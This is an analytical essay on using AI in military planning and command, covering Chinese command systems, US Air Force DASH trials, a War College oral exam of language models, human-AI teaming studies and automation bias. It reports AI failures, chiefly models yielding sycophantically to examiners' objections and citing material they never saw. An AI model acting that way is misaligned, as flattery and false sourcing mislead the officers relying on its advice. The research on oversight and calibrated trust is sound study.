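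A later Chinese system works beside battalion commanders. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes it as decision support and reports that the military has deployed it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that, in a simulated amphibious assault, the system made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders and identified relevant information with over 90 per cent accuracy. Neither figure measures the quality of its decisions.

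Officially, China still insists on human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the articles in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, that gave human commanders the final say over AI. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. These counts reflect the institution's position, not necessarily what its officers believe. Purges have removed five of the six men Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and Lim thinks Xi hopes machines will compensate for commanders he does not trust. If so, an army might come to follow an AI's plans because it lacked trusted officers, even when it had plenty of time. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-enabled command, warns that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command without removing it.

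### Authority, ownership and time

Officers hold their authority through a commission and are liable for how they use it. An AI has no commission, and if it gives an order, a court can still punish the officer who obeys but not the AI.

Defenders can reply that a supervisor may borrow authority. The executive officer's deadlines bind the S-4 because the commander backs them, and an AI manager's deadlines could bind for the same reason. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to place responsibility on a human further up the chain, though whom it should hold responsible is a separate question. Borrowed authority works well for an AI manager whose instructions the executive officer can cancel, but badly for an AI that is the de facto commander, because the person who lent the authority no longer controls its use.

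Letting machines send people to their deaths also raises a moral objection. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and it's hard to see how a machine could show them that respect. Sparrow and Henschke answer that soldiers already accept being used for a larger purpose when they enlist, and that human commanders sometimes sacrifice them too. But both philosophers still sense that putting machines in command ranks machines above people.

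A further problem is that commanders who sign a plan they cannot judge add no judgement of their own. When they approve other work they could not do themselves, such as an engineer's calculation of how much weight a bridge can bear, they can question the engineer and have another engineer check the figures. If nobody on the staff can judge the AI's plan as a whole, the commander has no similar basis for approving it. Lacey's remedy is better-educated officers, but this may be difficult because Lacey's system would take away some of the work that develops their judgement. According to The Cove's essay, commanders build judgement partly through repeated practice and add to a "cognitive debt" each time they rely on AI.

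The argument from speed is weakest in a planning staff. People have time to check a machine's answer if producing and checking it takes less time than the situation takes to change. In air defence, the situation may change within a few seconds. An automated gun that shoots down rockets can fire without human help. US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect that operators rarely overrule the gun. The brigade at the river has 24 hours to plan, and a 20-minute check uses 1.4 per cent of that time. Instant planning would give its battalions more time to prepare, but they would still have to rehearse and move bridges by truck.

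Supporters of AI command could answer that a staff has to plan as fast as the enemy does. If the enemy's headquarters can replan in ten minutes, a plan that took a day to write may be out of date by the time the battalions receive it. This concern is serious once the crossing begins, but much less so while both forces are still moving into place. A staff can prepare for it by deciding beforehand which changes the AI may make alone.

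### The river crossing with AI as a supervisor

The commander spends the first two hours writing the intent. Two battalions must be across by hour 72. The AI may move units between crossing sites without asking, but may not commit the reserve. Everyone must follow the AI's schedule unless the executive officer cancels an instruction.

The AI divides the planning into 70 tasks and gives 52 of them to other agents. The officers get the 18 that require driving, phoning or inspecting something in person. The engineer goes to test the river bank and the S-4 counts fuel trucks. When the bridge company reports a broken section, the AI moves the repair to the top of the list and wakes the maintenance officer. It also schedules the engineer to be in two places at once, and the executive officer cancels one of the trips.

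At hour 6, the AI presents a plan to cross at two sites at hour 60, before enemy reserves can arrive. This plan did best in 40,000 simulated crossings. The commander would have preferred one site, but the staff has no other plan to compare it with. When asked what could make the plan fail, the AI says it assumed the reserves will move only at night. The S-2 finds that they moved by day twice this week, so the AI brings the crossing forward to hour 56. The commander signs the order at hour 8 but cannot explain why two sites are better than one.

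At hour 57, after one battalion has crossed, artillery destroys the northern bridge. Within a minute, the AI sends the second battalion to the southern site. The new route runs through a village full of refugees, whom the commander's intent did not mention. The battalion's commander sees them, halts the column and radios the brigade commander, who sends the battalion along a farm track instead. The detour delays the battalion by 50 minutes. It finishes crossing by hour 62, and the brigade commander adds a paragraph about civilians to the intent.

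## How well AI plans, alone and with people

In the last river crossing, the commander signed a plan because it had done best in 40,000 simulations, but could not explain why two sites were better than one. An army that delegates this much depends on the AI planning well. Tests of AI planners have mostly compared their performance with that of people working without AI. A headquarters also needs to know how well its officers plan with the AI.

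### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The US Air Force compared AI with human planners three times in 2025, in trials it calls DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint, software companies and a team of military programmers built tools for one narrow decision and tested them in simulated battles. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 such decisions. The human planners were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

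DASH 1, in April, focused on working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. A ship, for example, might be a target, or it might need rescue or supplies. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then through similar ones with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that they made decisions seven times faster with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had alone, with about the same error rate. Since the battle managers used the tools second, some of the extra speed may have come from practice.

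In July, seven teams in DASH 2 built software to match weapons to targets. The matching is hard because one attack may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. The software gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 solutions per problem, more than anyone could read during a battle, so the ranking matters at least as much as the number of solutions.

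The same release describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

Days later, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave reporters a more cautious account. The AI had taken about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI's would not have worked without changes. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is an AI choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that people find such subtle errors harder to catch than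 absurd ones.

The two accounts could both be true. The release compares the AI's errors with people's, while General Claude describes only the AI's. Software can be as accurate as people and still be wrong often if the people are too. The release also reports that the software produces 30 times as many options, so at equal accuracy officers have 30 times as many errors to find.

In DASH 3, held in September, American, Canadian and British battle managers had to build whole courses of action. A bomber might approach its target by several routes, for instance, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, intelligence and protection from air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI system produced options in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent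 of their options met that standard.

### What the 97 per cent measured

Henley does not define "viable and tactically valid" or say who did the scoring. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told her that the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. A viable option was probably one that the available forces could carry out in time, and a tactically valid one was probably one that made sense as a way to fight. Neither term implies that an option was the best available, so a tool could score 97 per cent with a long list of safe but mediocre plans. Henley does not report that anyone played the options out to see which would win.

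The figure is also the score of the best of seven tools, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. The 48 per cent appears to describe the human planners as a group. Comparing the best tool with typical planners would make the tool look better even if the tools and the planners had the same average score.

Ohlund gave more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. People and AI received the same 20 or so pages of documents before the trial, but the winning company had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative so that its software could read them. The organisers deliberately stressed the human planners and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for the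 figures battle managers normally use.

The trial may also have missed the kind of mistake General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Henley does not say whether the effects they added ever included cloud making a weapon useless.

However, some of these conditions are normal in war. Staff officers are often tired and rushed, and they forget what they have read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. A brigade staff halfway through its 24 hours of planning may resemble the stressed battle managers more than rested ones, and could benefit from software that checks every option against every fuel figure. But nobody will have tidied the brigade's data beforehand, and some of it may be in the home-made spreadsheets and slides that CSET found. Ohlund also said that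 none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Whether people and machines worked together

All three trials put people and AI together at some point. The faster decisions in DASH 1 came from battle managers using the tools. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without software, and one airman told DefenseScoop that a task that used to take about ten minutes became much quicker. In DASH 3, an initially sceptical lieutenant found that some of the AI's options were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on.

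But the accuracy figures are for the software alone. The releases do not report how many valid options people and software produced together, so readers cannot tell whether the lieutenant's changes turned 80 per cent solutions into good plans or made some of them worse.

The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with MASH, a trial that linked the three decisions so that the output of one tool became the input of the next. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in about that time with the software. In July, the Air Force again compared crews with and without tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for that trial, but reports that later ones will include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".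 A brigade staff should learn more from those later trials, since its hardest choices are of this kind.

| Trial | Decision | Software by itself | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What actions are possible | Three times as many valid solutions as people; similar rate of error | Decisions seven times faster; no accuracy figure |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | About as accurate as people; 30 times as many options | Faster, by one airman's account; no accuracy figure |
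| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which full course of action to take | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people | No figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | No figure | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by a captain's estimate; no accuracy figure |

### An oral examination for AI

A planner also has to explain a plan and defend it against a commander's hard questions. The US Army War College tests its students on this with an oral examination at the end of their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton gave the same examination to four commercial language models in February and March 2026, in a test they call MilBench (*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026).

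Three panels, with eight examiners in all, questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 by voice. Each panel asked two or three questions from the official list and then pressed the model with follow-up questions. For one question, the model had to choose a region and explain how the United States should confront the most serious threat there. Examiners graded how well each model combined ideas from different courses, thought strategically and communicated. The models had no access to the course materials.

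All four models passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, an A. ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38 and Gemini averaged 3.28, all equivalent to a B-plus. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

The examiners knew they were grading AI, and their opinions varied widely. One said the models included some of the best students of the past five years, while another described a performance as "barely passing". Examiners who often used language models tended to grade more harshly. ChatGPT's marks included a B-minus, which the college counts as unsatisfactory. Boyce and colleagues found that Claude's lead over the other three models was statistically significant, but their test treats an examiner's three grades for one performance as separate observations. This makes the lead look more certain than it is, though Claude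 came first with every panel.

The conversations were more informative than the grades. Every model got worse as the session went on. After 10 to 15 minutes, Gemini's voice became garbled and its answers became repetitive. By 20 minutes, Grok was speaking in clipped bullet points. The voice software may have caused some of this decline, and a staff that typed its questions would avoid those faults. The models also made factual errors. ChatGPT described an outdated system for buying weapons as current and cited course material it had never received.

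The examiners also noticed that all the models gave way when challenged. Claude answered one objection with "Of course. You're right." An AI should concede real mistakes, but one that concedes whenever an officer objects would make a poor partner. In the river crossing, the fuel warning was useful because the AI stood by the part that was still true after the S-4 had corrected the rest.

The developers of all four models have since released stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the grades are a minimum for what AI can do in this examination. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the examination tests whether candidates understand strategic ideas, not whether they would make good decisions when lives depend on them. A model that passes can discuss strategy like a senior officer but may still be unable to write a workable order.

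The best commercial model may also be unavailable to a brigade in the field. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine models on military decisions, found that leading proprietary models consistently did better than open ones, and that realistic deployment limits severely damaged tactical decision-making. A unit that runs an open model on its own server, as Nichols recommends, may therefore get worse plans.

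### Situations without a precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf think AI cannot do one essential kind of planning, however well it performs in examinations. They contrast inductive reasoning, which predicts from past cases, with the abductive reasoning that Pfaff wants staffs to do. If the enemy put guns on the high ground at the last five rivers, the S-2 can infer by induction that they will probably be there at the sixth. If the guns leave the night before the crossing, past cases may not help, and the S-2 has to use abduction to work out what could explain the move.

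Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models can reason only inductively because they learn from existing text. War keeps producing new situations. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. They conclude that AI will fail when a commander most needs good advice.

Wilcox and Metcalf's main evidence is the cyber-attack exercise in which neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. In the exercise, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course worked with Scale AI's Donovan platform. The instructor remarked that students had tended to leave Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf think no amount of prompting could have led Donovan to mention it.

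Taiwan is an odd example of a situation without precedent, because people have written a great deal about a possible war over it, and a model trained on public text will have encountered much of that writing. When the MilBench panels let the models choose a region, all four chose the Indo-Pacific, and Boyce and colleagues suggest this was because so much public material covers it. Donovan's omissions probably came from answering only the question it was asked, not from a lack of information about Taiwan. An officer might be able to correct that by asking what the proposals had left out, but Wilcox and Metcalf do not report that anyone did.

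The model was also old. It was probably GPT-4o, which Wilcox and Metcalf say was used in another War College game 17 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it is several generations behind the models available now. One omission by such a model is weak support for a claim about what machines cannot do "by the nature of their very design". Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

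MilBench doesn't settle the matter either. Boyce and colleagues believe that unscripted follow-up questions come closer to testing abductive reasoning than ordinary benchmarks do, and all four models passed, but they also present their results as support for Wilcox and Metcalf. The questions concerned theories and examples that a well-read candidate would know, so a model could pass without explaining anything new. The models' tendency to give way may matter more in practice, since an AI could find the right explanation for the missing guns and abandon it as soon as the S-2 expressed doubt.

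Another weakness of the argument from design is that officers also learn from past cases and often explain new events by combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Wilcox and Metcalf reply that people turn ideas into understanding through lived experience, which a model lacks. Even if they are right, a model might still suggest an explanation worth investigating. Researchers could test this by adding an event with no close precedent to a scenario and comparing how soon staffs with and without a current model explain it.

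### Whether teams beat their better member

Researchers outside the armed forces have studied people and AI together much more thoroughly. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. Vaccaro et al. could therefore compare the combination with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

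To compare such different experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

On average, human-AI combinations had clearly better measured results than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (*g* = −0.23).

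This average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with AI systems that were equally accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
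| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones had little basis for overruling the AI, and often did so when it was right.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed losses when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and apparent gains when they created something (*g* = 0.19). Few of the tasks were creative, so the apparent gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. If this carries over to the MDMP, AI would help officers more when they draft courses of action than when they compare them. This suggests the opposite of what the brigade at Fort Polk did when it kept AI out of drafting the options.

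*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that those experiments came before today's leading language models, and that most used software that sorts things into categories. In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results, which gave them 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

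Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second result, because most studies never measured the AI by itself. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. On average, the newer studies do not show generative AI helping people and machines do better together than apart, as the researchers had hoped in 2024.

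Dividing the task between people and AI may help. Combinations that did so performed better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two working alone. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The new result is only an association, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only small samples of their agents' work. Since the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, most of the experiments probably used models older than today's best.

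Some combinations of a person and an AI do perform better than either would without the other. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much stock to order, a task similar to part of an S-4's job. A standard algorithm recommended an amount, a language model revised it and a person made the final decision. This arrangement scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two simpler ones, in which only a person or only the language model worked with the algorithm.

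The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. An intelligence section could apply this by having the S-2 and the AI estimate the enemy's plan separately before comparing answers. If the S-2 reads the AI's estimate first, the two are more likely to share a mistake. In the War College game that used GPT-4o, a team that started from the AI's flawed plan nearly lost.

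### Why a contest cannot settle the question

In DASH 3, the best AI tool scored 97 per cent on courses of action and officers scored 48. This gap does not show that officers should leave courses of action to the AI, because it does not measure how well people and AI would do together, which depends on what each of them does.

Suppose the best tool produces 100 options, 97 of them valid, and officers reviewing them judge valid and invalid options correctly 70 per cent of the time. They accept about 68 valid options and one invalid one, and reject the other 31, of which about 29 are valid. If they choose only from the accepted options, almost 99 per cent of their choices are valid, compared with 97 per cent for the tool alone. Losing the 29 valid options matters little, because the tool can produce more within a minute. But if the officers replace each rejected option with one of their own,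 and 48 per cent of those are valid, only about 83 of the final 100 are valid. The same officers using the same tool can therefore improve on its output or make it much worse, depending on what they do after rejecting an option.

A contest also leaves out information that officers have and the software lacks. The AI in DASH 3 worked from a prepared file. At the river, the engineer may have just learned by phone that a bridge section is broken, which would cause a plan that looks valid on the AI's data to fail. An officer who is worse than the AI at building options could still improve the plan by supplying that fact. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to keep early uses of AI narrow enough for operators to recognise a wrong answer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That would make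 it easier for officers to use their strengths, but would also rule out some of the complex problems on which the AI did best.

The right comparison also depends on what an army is willing to let the AI do alone. If a commander has to approve the plan, the army cannot leave the whole plan to the AI, so the comparison should be between officers planning with AI and officers planning without it. Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that officers would plan better with AI. A staff could let the AI do smaller jobs alone, such as checking that 12 annexes agree with the base order. For those jobs, the AI alone should be compared with the AI and an officer together, because the officer's changes could make the result better or worse.

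None of the trials with real staffs answers these questions, because none established whether staffs planned better with AI than without it. A better trial would give the same order to several similar staffs. One would plan without AI, another would correct the AI's drafts, and a third would write its own plan and have the AI criticise it. The AI would also produce a plan alone. Judges would assess the plans without knowing how each was made, and then an opposing team would try to defeat each one. The Air Force already runs crews with and without the tools, so it could start more simply, by publishing how many of the crews' final plans were valid.

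## Trust, over-reliance and checking

Officers who plan with an AI have to decide many times a day whether to accept what it produces. Human factors researchers studied this problem for decades before language models existed, mostly with pilots and industrial plant operators.

### What calibrated trust means

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability on the task warrants. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse". Later writers often call these over-reliance and under-reliance. An S-4 who copies an AI's fuel estimate into the order, although the AI often gets fuel wrong, is over-relying on it. Ignoring the AI's correct warning of a fuel shortage because it raised a false alarm last month would be under-reliance.

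Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, is a common cause of over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two resulting kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The AI's task list omitted the restriction on the northern road, and if the S-3 had not found it, using the road would have been an error of omission.

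In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argue that trust should also have good "resolution", which means that it should rise and fall with real differences in what the system can do. Suppose an AI is right on 95 per cent of questions about bridging and 60 per cent of questions about march times. Officers who accept 78 per cent of its answers on each subject look well calibrated, because the AI is right about 78 per cent of the time overall. But they trust it too little on bridging and too much on march times. This mistake is easy to make with language models because their abilities are so uneven.

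Trusting a system too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. By contrast, Myke Cohen's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) lists the incident as an example of trusting a system too much.

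### "The machine said it was okay"

The best-known example from a planning staff comes from a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Officers on a course for theatre army staffs were planning an operation for US Army Pacific, and one team had the Donovan platform, running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

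Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised it would not work. One still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

Anchoring and automation bias may both have affected the team. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears, whoever makes it, so a colonel's flawed plan might have held the team back just as much. The player's remark is better evidence of automation bias, because the player took the fact that a machine produced the plan as a reason to believe it. A staff could reduce anchoring by writing its own plan first, but this might not help an officer who assumes that the machine's plan must be better.

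This was one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare its mistakes with those of a team without AI. The players also found the flaw themselves, so the AI delayed their judgement but didn't replace it. A current model might well have allowed for the resource limits that GPT-4o missed. But a player who defers to a model that makes such mistakes would probably defer even more readily to one that rarely makes them.

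### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people follow an AI's advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. In some rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In other rounds they received no advice. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

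In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them too trusting before longer training makes them more careful. But the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time.

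In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, they estimate from a statistical model that the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

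The cadets were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, while the public identified 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

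Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest widespread under-reliance. This figure is probably far too high, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The figure for cadets comes from 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). It therefore seems to include, as rejections, rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

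Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, but the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The cadets were responding to an assurance, much as a staff might respond to a company's claim that 97 per cent of its software's plans are valid. Relying on such an assurance is sensible only if it is true and applies to the task.

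In the easier rounds, cadets could check the AI by comparing the picture with a guide. Planners have no such guide for judging a course of action, so the cadets' low error rate is weak evidence that they would reject a bad plan.

### An AI that decides as its user would

Some decisions have no right answer to check an AI's choice against, because experienced people with the same facts accept different risks. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will delegate such decisions more readily to an AI that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with medical triage in small units and then move to mass-casualty events.

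Researchers first use test cases to measure a person's priorities, such as how strongly a medic favours patients from his or her own unit. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one contractor's software then imitates that person. A language model scores how strongly each option reflects the priority, and a formula chooses the option whose score is closest to the person's. If a medic scores 0.7 on favouring the unit and two options score 0.2 and 0.8, the software chooses the second.

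McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When required to delegate to one of two AIs, participants chose the one matched to their priorities over an unmatched one 85 per cent of the time, which equals the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. Because participants could not keep the decision for themselves, the figure shows which AI they preferred, but not how many would have delegated if given the choice. A closer match also went with higher ratings of trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

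British researchers ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. This design should help separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, but Dstl's account includes no results.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations increase trust. The US Army and DARPA funded this pilot study as part of the In the Moment program. The researchers asked 263 civilians without medical training to make triage decisions, then showed them a simulated decision-maker that made either the same choices or the opposite ones. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. Trust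 appeared to be lower without explanations, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. Their statistics do not support this, because the estimated effect of removing explanations was smaller when people agreed.

These studies show that people like to delegate to a system that chooses as they would, but none establishes that the AI deserved their trust. An AI matched to the commander's tolerance for risk could sensibly reorder units at the river while the commander slept, but it would be a poor critic of the commander's plan because it would tend to accept the same risks.

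Cohen points out that explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In his example, an airport security officer may think an AI's reported confidence of 90 per cent is too low to let a bag through, while a clinician may find the same figure implausibly high for a diagnosis. Cohen wants researchers to judge the decisions that people and AI reach together, because the user's trust in the AI is no longer an adequate measure.

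### Why a reliable system can be dangerous

Pfaff takes a claim from *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 book by John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. The argument is that people who supervise a machine that seldom fails let their attention wander because they rarely find anything wrong, whereas frequent failures would keep them alert. They also get out of practice at the work and start to assume that the machine is right, and it may work too fast for them to follow.

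Experiments support part of this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. But a more accurate AI gives its users fewer chances to make such errors, so whether a staff ends up worse off depends on which effect is larger.

A calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let *r* be the share of an AI's plans that are sound, and *c* the share of flawed plans that a human checker catches. The share of all plans that are flawed and get past the checker is (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). The numbers in the table are invented.

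| Sound plans (*r*) | Flawed plans caught (*c*) | Plans checked | Flawed plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 100 | 6 |
| 80% | 30% | 100 | 14 |
| 97% | 30% | 100 | About 2 |
| 97% | 30% | 1,000 | 21 |

An officer who checks ten plans a day from an AI that is right about 70 per cent of the time will see about three flawed ones, which is enough to stay alert. If the officer catches 80 per cent of the flawed plans, the staff misses about 6 in every 100 plans produced. With an AI that is right 97 per cent of the time, a flawed plan turns up about once every three days. If the officer gets bored and catches only 30 per cent of these, the staff misses about 2 in every 100 plans, and if the officer stops checking altogether, it misses 3.

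The claim fits a moderate improvement better. In the second row, the AI improves from 70 to 80 per cent, but the checker is just as bored, and the number of missed flaws more than doubles. With a checker this bored, the AI has to be right more than about 91 per cent of the time for the staff to be better off than with the first AI.

When 97 per cent of the AI's plans are sound, the danger comes from using it more. People give more work to a system they trust, and if ten times as many plans pass through the same bored checker, 21 flawed ones get past. These flaws matter only if somebody carries out the plans. A brigade that generates 1,000 crossing plans crosses the river only once, and about 2 per cent of the plans its checker accepts are flawed, compared with 8 per cent for the first AI. But a headquarters whose agents revise fuel deliveries, routes and artillery tasks every hour carries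 out hundreds of small plans.

The calculation also treats every flaw as equally serious. A commander who has come to trust the AI may keep fewer spare rafts or give a unit less time to reach the river. One missed error could then do more damage than several did when the staff planned for errors.

Pfaff proposes judging the fit of the whole headquarters instead of the AI's reliability alone. A staff that did so would still need to know how many flaws in plans its checkers catch, which none of the experiments with cadets or medics measured.

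### What officers lose when they no longer draft

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with its failures. Yet people need to do the routine work to stay skilled enough to deal with them. In the river crossing with AI tools, the engineer noticed that the AI had overestimated a march by 45 minutes. An engineer who had only ever approved an AI's march tables might not have noticed the error or known how to recalculate the time.

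Junior officers are most at risk because they may never acquire the skill. The lieutenants who draft annexes today will be checking them as majors in ten years. If they caught 60 per cent of flawed plans instead of 80, twice as many would get past them, however good the AI was.

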